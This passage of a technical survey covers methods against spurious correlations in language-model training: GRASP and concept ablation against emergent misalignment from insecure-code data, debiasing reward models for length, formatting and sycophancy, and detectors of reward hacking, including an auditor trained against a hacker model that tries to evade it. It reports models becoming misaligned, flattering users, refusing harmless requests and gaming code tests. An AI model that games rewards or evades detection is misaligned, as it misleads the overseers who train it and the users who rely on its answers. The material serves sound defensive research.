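The study used one small network design, so its ranking of the methods may not hold for other designs. The difficulty with two validation images would arise with any network.

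### Muting features during fine-tuning

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to look for a confounder inside a network without sorting the data into groups. An autoencoder of this kind learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few features from a long list:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j.$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature j, $a_j$ is how active it is, b is a constant, and most of the $a_j$ are zero for any given input. A person looks at the inputs that activate a feature and decides what it represents. If that is "water in the background", subtracting $a_j d_j$ removes the feature's contribution.

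Muting autoencoder features works if the confounder has its own features and somebody recognises them. If the autoencoder spreads the background over dozens of features, muting one leaves the others active. If a single feature combines water with webbed feet, muting it also damages the representation of the bird.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, mutes unwanted concepts while a language model is being fine-tuned. At chosen layers, it removes the part of the representation r that lies along the concept's direction v:

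$$r \leftarrow r - (r\cdot v)\,v.$$

The model then can't reduce its loss by using the concept, so training is less likely to make the model rely on it. One version takes its directions from a sparse autoencoder, and another from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation.

The test case comes from Betley and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also became misaligned on unrelated questions. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains this as confounding. Whoever prepared the data wanted code written as if by a malicious programmer hiding flaws, so the model learned both insecure coding and malice from every example. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as teaching material, the misalignment didn't appear.

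In this test, the autoencoder version of CAFT reduced misaligned answers from 4.0% to 2.4%, and the principal-component version reduced them to 0.5%. Both made the model somewhat worse at the task it was supposed to learn.

### Reading the confounder from the weight change

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues want to find the unwanted factor without anyone labelling or recognising it. They also object to deleting a concept from the representation, because the model may have legitimate uses for it. Their method, GRASP, leaves the concept in place and tries to stop fine-tuning from creating new reliance on it.

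They look at ΔW, the change that fine-tuning makes to one of the model's weight matrices. It is roughly the sum of the pushes, or gradients, from all the training examples. They assume that each push is the sum of a spurious part and a task part, and that:

- The spurious part always has the same direction, $u_S v_S^\top$, and only its size varies. This matrix detects one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output.
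- The task is varied, so its average push μ is spread fairly evenly over r directions. Insecure code, for example, includes many kinds of vulnerability.
- The average size of the spurious push, $\bar\alpha$, is much larger than the size of μ.

The argument for the last assumption is that the original model can already code but has no basis for predicting that a malicious programmer wrote every example. It would therefore have more to learn about the malice than about coding, even though the data are meant to teach coding.

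Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simple matrices of the same form, ordered by size. If the assumptions hold, the largest one, $u_1 v_1^\top$, should be close to the spurious direction:

$$|u_1^\top u_S|\,|v_1^\top v_S| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2\lVert\mu\rVert}{\bar\alpha\sqrt r} - (\text{noise}).$$

A value of 1 would mean the two directions are identical. The noise term shrinks as the dataset grows. The proof compares the spurious push, which is concentrated in one direction, with the task's push, which is at most $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt r$ in any single direction. For a task that covers 25 directions, the bound is 0.9 if the task's push is a quarter as large as the spurious one, 0.6 if the two are equally large, and zero, which guarantees nothing, if the task's push is 2.5 times as large.

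GRASP then has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. Find the top direction of the change in each weight matrix, then discard the fine-tuned model.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, removing from every gradient the part that lies along that direction.

Step 3 also removes some of what is useful for the task. The loss is at most about $1/\sqrt r$ of the task's average push, or 20% for $r = 25$ directions.

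In the insecure-code experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters and asked it eight general questions 100 times each. They also measured how often it produced vulnerable code on 1,000 new prompts, which was the task it was meant to learn. These are the results, with incoherent answers left out of the misalignment figures:

| Method | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code |
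|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 pass through the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The two rows with a labelled direction use the same projection as GRASP, but take the direction from answers that a judge had marked as aligned or misaligned. With more training, the misalignment came back when using the labelled directions, but not with GRASP. This is good evidence that the top direction represented the malice. If it had mainly represented the coding task, removing it would have ruined performance on that task.

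GRASP's lead over CAFT is less certain. GRASP produced no misaligned answers out of 800, but that is compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%, close to the 0.5% for CAFT with principal components. GRASP also needed a third pass to outperform the autoencoder version of CAFT on the task.

The second experiment fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on subtly wrong medical advice. GRASP reduced the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, and the model followed the style of the medical data as closely as after ordinary fine-tuning. Muting the same direction in the representation during training left 1.3% of answers misaligned, but the model followed the style more closely. Muting it only when the model was in use left 0.3% misaligned, but the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 questions.

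The third experiment used 3,407 real Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of which leaned politically right. The measured probability of a right-leaning answer to unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, but only to 0.397 with GRASP. The paper also reports better financial content with GRASP than with ordinary fine-tuning (0.99 out of 5 compared with 0.77), but both scores are below the 1.69 the model had before any fine-tuning.

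### When the correlation is natural

GRASP's guarantee depends on the original model not already associating the confounder with the task. If it does, as it might associate a teacher's tone with deliberately flawed code, the spurious push from fine-tuning is small, so the third assumption fails and the bound doesn't apply. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the method shouldn't flag a normal association.

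The decomposition still returns a top direction, but in such a case that direction may well belong to the task, and removing it would hurt the model for no benefit. The researchers suggest inspecting the direction and checking that the largest singular value is much larger than the next one. On average, it was 2.3 times as large in the medical experiments and 2.8 times as large in the political ones. A gap like this shows that one direction dominates, but a narrow task could produce the same gap. The researchers chose all three datasets because the assumptions plausibly held for them, so the experiments don't show how often the method would remove something useful on other datasets.

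Natural correlations can also be harmful. If a language model already associates paralegals with women, fine-tuning it on a confounded set of biographies teaches it little more about gender. Much of that shortcut is in the weights before fine-tuning starts, and GRASP is designed to leave it there.

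## Removing length, style and flattery from reward models

A reward model learns from human comparisons to score a language model's outputs, and developers then train the language model to produce outputs that score highly. The answers people prefer tend to be longer, more heavily formatted and more agreeable than the ones they reject, so a reward model can do well in training by rewarding those features. In terms of the bird example, the label is which of two answers people preferred, and the confounder might be which is longer.

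Flattery, or sycophancy, is harder to correct for than length. A program can count words, but deciding whether an answer merely tells users what they want to hear takes judgement, and agreeing with a user is correct whenever the user is right. RM-Bench, which researchers have used to test several of the methods below, covers only length and formatting.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer y to a prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model converts the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer:

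$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer people chose.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures from Singhal and colleagues showing that annotators chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data amplified this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. This could happen because, if people choose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, a model that learned only that pattern would score the longer answer higher in every pair.

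### How RM-Bench exposes a preference for style

RM-Bench starts with pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to prompts about chat, code, maths and safety. A language model rewrites each answer so that it exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Combining every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three splits:

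| Right answer | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The Easy and Hard splits correspond to the matching and mismatching images in the bird example. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Google's 2024 model Gemma 2 9B on the public Skywork dataset. It was right on 87.6% of Easy comparisons, 70.6% of Normal ones and 42.4% of Hard ones. Guessing would give 50%, so style misled the model often enough on the Hard split to make it less accurate than chance.

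If the model stopped responding to style but judged content as well as before, it should score about 70.6%, its current Normal score, on all three splits. Its overall accuracy would then rise by nearly four points, from 66.9%.

### Training on pairs of equal quality

One way to correct the data is to add ties, pairs of equally good answers that differ in features such as length. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) choose the "winner" of each tie at random and mix the ties with ordinary comparisons, without changing the loss function.

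Their analysis concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO puts an implicit score into the Bradley-Terry loss,

$$\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where π is the probability the model now gives the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant.

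Suppose the score depends only on quality and length, and we scale both so that the difference between two answers has a mean square of 1. Let $\mu_q$ and $\mu_s$ be the average leads of preferred answers over rejected ones in quality and length, and let $r$ be the average product of the two differences. As long as the score differences stay small, DPO with unlimited data gives length a weight of

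$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s - r\mu_q}{1-r^2}.$$

If $r$ is 0.4 and preferred answers lead by 0.5 in quality, that accounts for a lead of 0.2 in length. If their actual lead in length is 0.3, length gets a weight of 0.12 in units of 2/β. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind only makes the estimate of that weight more precise.

Moya and colleagues describe two ways that length gains weight: preferred answers are longer on average, and length correlates with quality. The two effects can cancel in the formula, and they cancel completely if quality alone determines people's choices and the differences in quality and length are jointly Gaussian. Moya and colleagues allow for this in their theorem by claiming only that the weight is "generically" nonzero. A correlation between length and quality therefore doesn't by itself guarantee a lasting bias.

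Ties increase the denominator without changing the numerator. If they make up a share $t$ of the training data and their length differences have a mean square of $\sigma^2$, the denominator becomes $1 - r^2 + t\sigma^2/(1-t)$. When a quarter of the data are ties and $\sigma^2 = 5$, the weight on length falls from 0.12 to 0.04, while the weight on quality rises slightly.

The random labels work because a wrong prediction raises the loss more than a right one lowers it. If the model scores one of two tied answers two points above the other, its loss is 0.13 when the label agrees and 2.13 when it doesn't, an average of 1.13. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way, so training pushes the scores together.

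In an experiment with a small neural network, accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed stayed near 25% as the number of ordinary comparisons grew from 2,000 to 128,000. With ties as a quarter of the data, it reached about 70%. The researchers also trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating helped determine which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age had a correlation of 0.99 with hotel quality in training. These are the accuracies on new pairs:

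| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With ties that differ little in spurious features | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With ties that differ greatly in spurious features | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of tie training used the same amount of extra data, so the amount of data can't explain the difference between them. Oddly, the last model did better on the test with a reversed correlation than on the test with none, probably because the uncorrelated test was harder for some unrelated reason.

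### What ties require from the judge

Training on ties can reduce reliance on features that nobody has named, provided some tied pairs happen to differ in them. The LessWrong post *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* stresses this advantage. Alternatively, collecting pairs in which the better answer is shorter or less flattering reduces the bias more per example, but this works only for features that someone can identify and measure.

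However, somebody still has to judge that two answers are equally good. If the judge overrates polish, a polished answer judged equal to a plain one is really worse, and training on that tie teaches the model to overrate polish too. The researchers accept this limit in their replies to comments on the post. Ties from a careful judge can correct biases that a hasty judge would miss, but not biases that both judges share.

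Adding ties may also hurt performance on ordinary tasks. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding tied pairs to standard DPO worsened performance on translation and summarisation. Two variants of DPO that give ties their own probability avoided this drop.

A follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, October 2026), examines which ties are worth including. It makes each tie by copying a preferred answer and changing only its spurious features, then estimates how much training on that tie would reduce the model's reliance on those features. A tie has no effect if the model already gives both versions the same score, and some ties increase that reliance.

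The full estimate takes a lot of computation, but simply choosing the ties with the largest score differences worked about as well. With 500 ties and the correlation reversed, this rule raised accuracy on a hotel task to 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a second task, people preferred the safer of two answers, and the researchers had inserted emojis that usually favoured the safe one. The rule reached 68.4% accuracy on this task, compared with 59.3% for random ties.

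The rule could backfire on natural data, where some pairs in the pool may not really be equal. A large score difference may then mean that the model has correctly scored the better answer higher, but the rule would still select that pair as a tie. In these experiments, a program could replace hotel details or delete emojis without affecting quality. Shortening an answer without making it worse is much harder, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties.

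### Reweighting comparisons by their measured influence

Patterning, the method Wang and colleagues use, keeps the existing comparisons and changes their weights. The weights in the bird example depended on how rare each group was. Patterning instead measures how each training pair affects performance on the RM-Bench splits:

1. Train a reward model in the ordinary way.
2. Sample many slightly altered versions of its parameters that still fit the training data well.
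3. For each training pair, measure how its loss varies with the loss on each split across these versions.
4. Compute weights that should move the split losses in the desired direction, and train a new model with them.

Step 3 produces a number called a susceptibility for each split i and training pair j:

$$\chi_{ij} = -\text{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on the split, $\ell_j$ is the loss on the pair and L is the average training loss. If the versions that fit a pair unusually well also tend to do well on Hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss.

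The weight of pair j is then

$$w_j = 1 + \alpha\,(\chi^{+}d\mu)_j.$$

Here $d\mu$ lists the desired changes in the split losses, and $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which finds the smallest change in weights that would produce them if the response were linear. The constant α sets the strength. For the main experiment, the researchers chose $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$ to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. About 5% of the pairs got a negative weight, so the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in those pairs and used the weight's absolute value.

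A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, so it controlled 15 losses. The table shows accuracies averaged over five training runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| Test | Ordinary training | Three targets | Fifteen targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
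| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, so the model relied much less on style. But it gained 14.2 points on Hard and lost 14.0 on Easy, and its overall accuracy was flat. The gain on Hard also varied by domain, with accuracy rising from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat but only from 29.1% to 29.4% on code.

The researchers used RM-Bench's splits both to guide the reweighting and to measure its success, so these gains are not an independent test. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets and the strength. The fall in RewardBench 2 accuracy is therefore a reason for caution about the gains, especially for the version with 15 targets, which scores higher on RM-Bench.

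Some evidence suggests that the weights capture more than length. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23, and reweighting by length alone did far worse. It made the model more accurate on Hard than on Easy and reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more. Weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model. Reusing the weights matters because computing them took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

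### Changing the loss

A penalty in the loss can target a bias directly if each comparison comes with a label for it. Earlier penalties for reward models often measure only linear correlation with the bias, a weakness that Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, set out to avoid. They use mutual information, written I, which is zero only when two variables are completely independent. Their method, DIR, aims to maximise

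$$I(\text{predicted preference};\,\text{the two answers}) - \lambda\, I(\text{predicted preference};\,b),$$

where b is the bias label, for example which answer is longer, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Neither term can be computed exactly. Minimising the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss increases a lower bound on the first. For the second, a small network q predicts b from the representations H of the two answers, much like the adversary described earlier. The penalty is the average of

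$$\log q(b_i \mid H_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid H_i)$$

over the B pairs in a batch. It compares how well q predicts a pair's own bias label with how well it predicts labels drawn from the whole batch. If the representations contain no information about b, the two are equal on average and the penalty is zero.

The penalty is only an upper bound on the information, and sometimes a loose one. If b has two equally common values and q always gives the correct one a probability of 90%, the penalty is 1.10, but b can carry at most 0.69 units of information. The bound also depends on how well q has learned to predict b. Li and colleagues report that DIR outperformed earlier corrections in tests on length, formatting and sycophancy.

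CausalRM tries to do without bias labels. As Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, it splits each answer's representation into a causal part, $z^c$, and a non-causal part, $z^{nc}$. Only the causal part feeds the reward score. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 K_c + \lambda_2 K_{nc} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{rec}} - \lambda_4 L_{\text{adv}}.$$

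$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss, and $K_c$ and $K_{nc}$ limit how much information each part can hold. $L_{\text{rec}}$ measures how badly the two parts together reconstruct the original representation. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of an adversary trained to predict people's preferences from $z^{nc}$, so subtracting it pushes information about preferences out of the non-causal part.

It isn't clear that this objective keeps length out of the causal part. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, length helps predict their preferences, so the preference loss rewards keeping it in the causal part and the adversary penalises leaving it in the non-causal part. The limit on information might still remove length if it adds too little to the predictions, but it would put the same pressure on an equally weak sign of real quality.

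Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on maths and dialogue with models of about seven billion parameters. They report that it was more accurate than earlier reward models and less sensitive to length and sycophancy. These results may be sound, but the objective alone doesn't explain them.

### Intervening after training

*SteerRM* (2026) changes an existing reward model's internal features without retraining it. It uses pairs of answers with identical content, one in Markdown and one in plain text, to find the sparse-autoencoder features that respond to formatting. It then suppresses those features whenever the model scores an answer. The pairs are much like ties, but SteerRM uses them to locate the bias instead of training it away.

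Wang and colleagues quote a best gain on Hard of 10.3 points for the main version of SteerRM, with a loss of 5.5 on Easy and an overall gain of 1.6. A variant that used RM-Bench answers to find its features gained 13.2 points on Hard with another reward model. This is close to the 14.2 from patterning, which also used RM-Bench to design its correction, but the two methods started from different reward models. SteerRM needs an autoencoder that suits the reward model, though public ones exist for some model families.

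In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (April 2026), Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida proposed a method that changes the activity of individual neurons to reduce bias from five features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold text, and the overlap between an answer's words and the question's. Using 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature. When the reward model scores an answer, they replace each of those neurons' activity with its median over the examples. Those neurons then have the same values for every answer, so they can't contribute to differences in score.

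They compared this with two corrections for length alone. One subtracts 0.001 points for every character. The other fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. These are the RM-Bench accuracies for FsfairX, a reward model built from Llama 3:

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Penalty per character | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
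| Subtracting the length curve | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Replacing neuron activity | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The neuron method changes almost nothing on this model. It therefore avoids the usual loss on Easy, which Shinoda and colleagues emphasise, but Hard accuracy falls slightly. The crude character penalty had the best overall score, and it raised RewardBench accuracy from 86.7% to 89.7%, while the neuron method reached 86.8%. The neuron method did somewhat better on GRM, a smaller reward model, where Hard accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% and Easy fell by half a point.

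Subtracting the length curve overcorrected, turning the model's bias toward elaborate answers into a bias against them. The resulting model was 20 points more accurate when the right answer had the plainer style.

### When the longer answer is better

Removing length is harder to justify than removing a photograph's background, because useful detail takes words. Li and colleagues point out that annotators are instructed to choose the more informative answer, which is often the longer one. A reward model should ignore padding but still give credit for supplying a missing step or a relevant warning.

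Ties can teach a reward model to distinguish repetition from useful information. If two answers contain the same useful information but one repeats itself, training on them as a tie reduces the reward for repetition. Ordinary comparisons still train the model to reward information. But if the shorter answer omits a useful step, treating the pair as a tie trains the model to give that step no reward.

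Patterning shows what can happen without such pairs. RM-Bench includes harmless requests that a model should answer, not refuse. When the helpful answer was also the more elaborate one, the reweighted model's accuracy on these requests fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, about chance. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of an answer at least twice as long. The method had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and had swapped the labels of 27% of them.

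The researchers reset those weights to 1 and trained again. This cut the accuracy loss from 44 points to 13, while the overall gain on Hard stayed at 14.6 points. Even without this change, the version with 15 targets lost only 1.7 points on the same comparisons, because it had a separate target for requests that deserve an answer.

DIR's stated goal has the same problem as the unweighted penalties on bird images. If the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, even a perfect judge's choices help predict which answer is longer. The published training procedure is less strict because it always lists the preferred answer first, so it compares only pairs with the same outcome. A perfect judge can meet this looser requirement if quality looks the same whether the preferred answer is longer or shorter. But if longer answers are preferred because they contain more detail, the penalty will still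 discourage the model from representing that detail.

Correcting for length can also penalize useful content. The character penalty takes 0.1 points from an answer for every extra 100 characters, whether they contain a safety warning or a pleasantry. Replacing neuron activity can do similar damage if the neurons that track length also respond to detail. SteerRM largely avoids this problem by targeting formatting, although a table or a numbered list can also make an answer better.

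RM-Bench can detect only some of this damage because each of its comparisons pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. It can't show whether a corrected model still gives a higher score to the more complete of two correct answers. Testing that would require pairs of correct answers, some in which the longer answer adds useful detail and others in which it adds only padding.

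## Detecting proxy rewards that diverge from the true objective

RM-Bench tests a reward model on a fixed set of answers, its audit distribution. Once a language model trains against the reward model, it produces different answers. Whatever the reward model overrates becomes more common, including kinds of answer that were too rare to affect the audit. The outputs of the optimised model form the policy-induced distribution, and a reward model can do well on the first distribution and badly on the second. (A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, such as a language model with a particular set of weights.)

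A proxy reward is the score that training maximises in place of the true objective. Examples include reward models, programs that check the final answer to a maths problem, and sets of tests for code. Besides biased preference data, sources of error include bugs in a checker and prompts that accidentally contain the answer.

### How optimisation breaks a correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues. It starts from a reference policy, usually the model before this training, and measures the correlation between the proxy reward P and the true reward T on that policy's outputs:

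$$r = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\frac{P-\mu_P}{\sigma_P}\cdot\frac{T-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right].$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when r is positive but optimising P produces a policy with a lower expected true reward than the reference policy.

Suppose a reference policy gives three kinds of answer:

| Answer | Share | Proxy reward | True reward |
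|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 1% | 2 | 0 |

An exploit might be confident padding that the reward model scores as an excellent answer. Because exploits are rare, the correlation between the proxy reward and the true reward is 0.92. But a policy that maximises the proxy reward produces only exploits, so the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.

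Developers usually limit how far a model can drift from the reference policy. KL-regularised training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[P] - \beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new policy's outputs. The best policy multiplies each output's original probability by $\exp(P/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, so a smaller β allows more drift.

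Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged. It samples N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. In the example, the two methods give these results:

| Method | Average proxy reward | Correct answers | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.52 | 50% | 1% |
| KL-regularised, β = 0.5 | 1.01 | 78% | 12% |
| KL-regularised, β = 0.25 | 1.51 | 47% | 52% |
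| Best of 6 | 1.04 | 93% | 6% |
| Best of 100 | 1.63 | 37% | 63% |

Under both methods, optimisation improves performance on the true objective at first but harms it if taken too far. The proxy reward rises throughout, so the developer can't use it to decide when to stop. A policy can also produce some exploits without meeting the definition of hacking. For example, 12% of the answers from the policy with β = 0.5 are exploits, but it isn't hacking because it still outperforms the reference policy.

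### When a proxy reward cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward unhackable if switching from one policy to another never raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward.

Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy and every sufficiently small adjustment to it. The set of all randomised policies qualifies. On such a set, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if either reward is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same expected value.

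This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum, with weights that depend on how often each action occurs in each situation. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some small shift in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other. In the example, replacing one correct answer in 100 with an exploit raises the average proxy reward by 0.01 and lowers the average true reward by the same amount.

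The result for finite sets of policies is less restrictive. If at least two of the policies behave differently, an unhackable proxy reward always exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. The proxy may score two policies equally when one is better under the true reward, but it never reverses their order. This result could help a developer choose among a few finished models. The stricter theorem is more relevant during training, because training adjusts a network's weights almost continuously.

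A proxy reward can't realistically match the true objective perfectly, so developers need a way to notice when the two diverge. Each detector below uses an auxiliary signal that the proxy reward doesn't provide.

### Features that are unusually active on known hacks

*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks for the features that inflate the reward. The method needs answers from the model before and after training and roughly 100 to 500 known examples of reward hacking, but it doesn't need the original reward model.

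The method first reconstructs a reward from the change in the model's behaviour. KL-regularised training makes high-reward answers more probable, so the reward is proportional to $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a constant for each prompt. To estimate the reward, a network learns to pick out the trained model's answer from a set that also contains four answers from the original model.

A sparse autoencoder then splits the reconstructed reward into contributions from individual features. For each feature i, the method compares its average contribution on the known hacks, $\bar H_i$, with the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of its contribution on ordinary answers:

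$$z_i = \frac{\bar H_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The method flags a feature if $\bar H_i$ is positive and $z_i$ is above 2. Suppose restating the question usually adds 0.1 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.7 on the known hacks. Its z-score is 3, so the method flags it. A helpfulness feature that usually adds 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds 1.2 on the hacks has a z-score of only 0.4. The method doesn't flag this feature, even though it adds more to the reward than restating the question does, because 1.2 is within its normal range.

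The hacking score is the total contribution of the flagged features. The researchers tested it mostly with Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. The score's AUC was 0.91 on a synthetic task with a known true reward, 0.88 on length bias and 0.86 on excessive refusals, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the proxy reward alone. The paper claims a precision above 90%, but it doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so it is hard to tell how many good answers the method would flag.

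Penalising the flagged features in further training raised the true reward on the synthetic task from 3.52 to 4.38, compared with 3.78 for ordinary KL regularisation. A version that used less compute reached 4.12 by sampling 16 answers per prompt and training on the one with the highest corrected reward.

A high z-score doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. If most of the known hacks are about medicine, features that respond to medical vocabulary could pass the threshold too. The examples of hacks should therefore cover the same topics as the ordinary answers.

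With thousands of labelled examples, a simpler detector may be enough. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, trained a network of 14 million parameters on records of AI agents carrying out computer tasks. A linear probe on its representations caught 83% of hacks at a false-alarm rate of 5%. But the dataset's creators had told the agents to hack, then used a language model to remove any mention of this instruction from the hacked records. The honest records were not rewritten, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise the rewriter's style. A version trained without the agents' written reasoning caught only 23% of hacks at the same false-alarm rate.

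### An auditor trained against a hacker

Collecting known reward hacks requires some idea of what they look like. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second language model, the hacker, to find them. The method needs no labelled hacks, but it does need the reward model's internal representations and a set of trusted answers that people preferred.

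The hacker tries to earn a high proxy reward without being detected. The auditor, a small network, uses the reward model's representation of an answer to estimate the probability A that the answer is genuine. Its examples of genuine answers are the preferred answers in the training data, which are first checked against a measure of true performance.

Choosing the exploits is harder because some of the hacker's high-scoring answers may be good. The method gives each a suspicion score,

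$$S = (1-C)\,G.$$

G is the amount by which the hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. C measures whether the hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 2 and the hacker's answer 4, G is 2. If C is 0.9, S is 0.2 and the hacker's answer looks like a better version of the preferred one. If C is 0.1, S is 1.8 and the answer is a likely exploit.

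After this contest, the auditor's weights stay fixed and a fresh copy of the original model trains on the reward

$$P_{\text{gated}} = P\,A^\gamma,$$

where γ sets how harshly the auditor's doubts count. In one test, the researchers compared 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits that the reward model scored almost equally, at 0.91 and 0.89 on average. The auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, an answer at the first value keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. The scores must be positive for this to work, since multiplying a negative reward by a small number would raise it.

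On high-scoring answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the error rates were:

| Task | False alarms | Missed exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6.8% | 8.6% |
| Length | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Gaming code tests | 5.6% | 5.2% |

Error rates this low imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on every task, but the paper reports an average of 0.82 elsewhere. These results must come from different test sets, so the table may understate error rates on harder cases.

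Even these error rates would produce many false alarms when exploits are rare. If 100 of 10,000 programs gamed their tests, the auditor would catch about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 554 honest ones. Checking so many false alarms would be tedious for a human reviewer, but they are tolerable in training because each one only reduces the reward for one good answer.

Training Llama-3.1-8B on the ordinary proxy reward raised its sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%. With the auditor, the rate was 36.4%, and helpfulness was almost the same as with ordinary training. The share of programs that gamed their tests was 56.9% with ordinary training and 18.4% with the auditor. Retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers without the auditor gave a share of 32.3%, so the auditor seems to add something beyond the hacker's examples.

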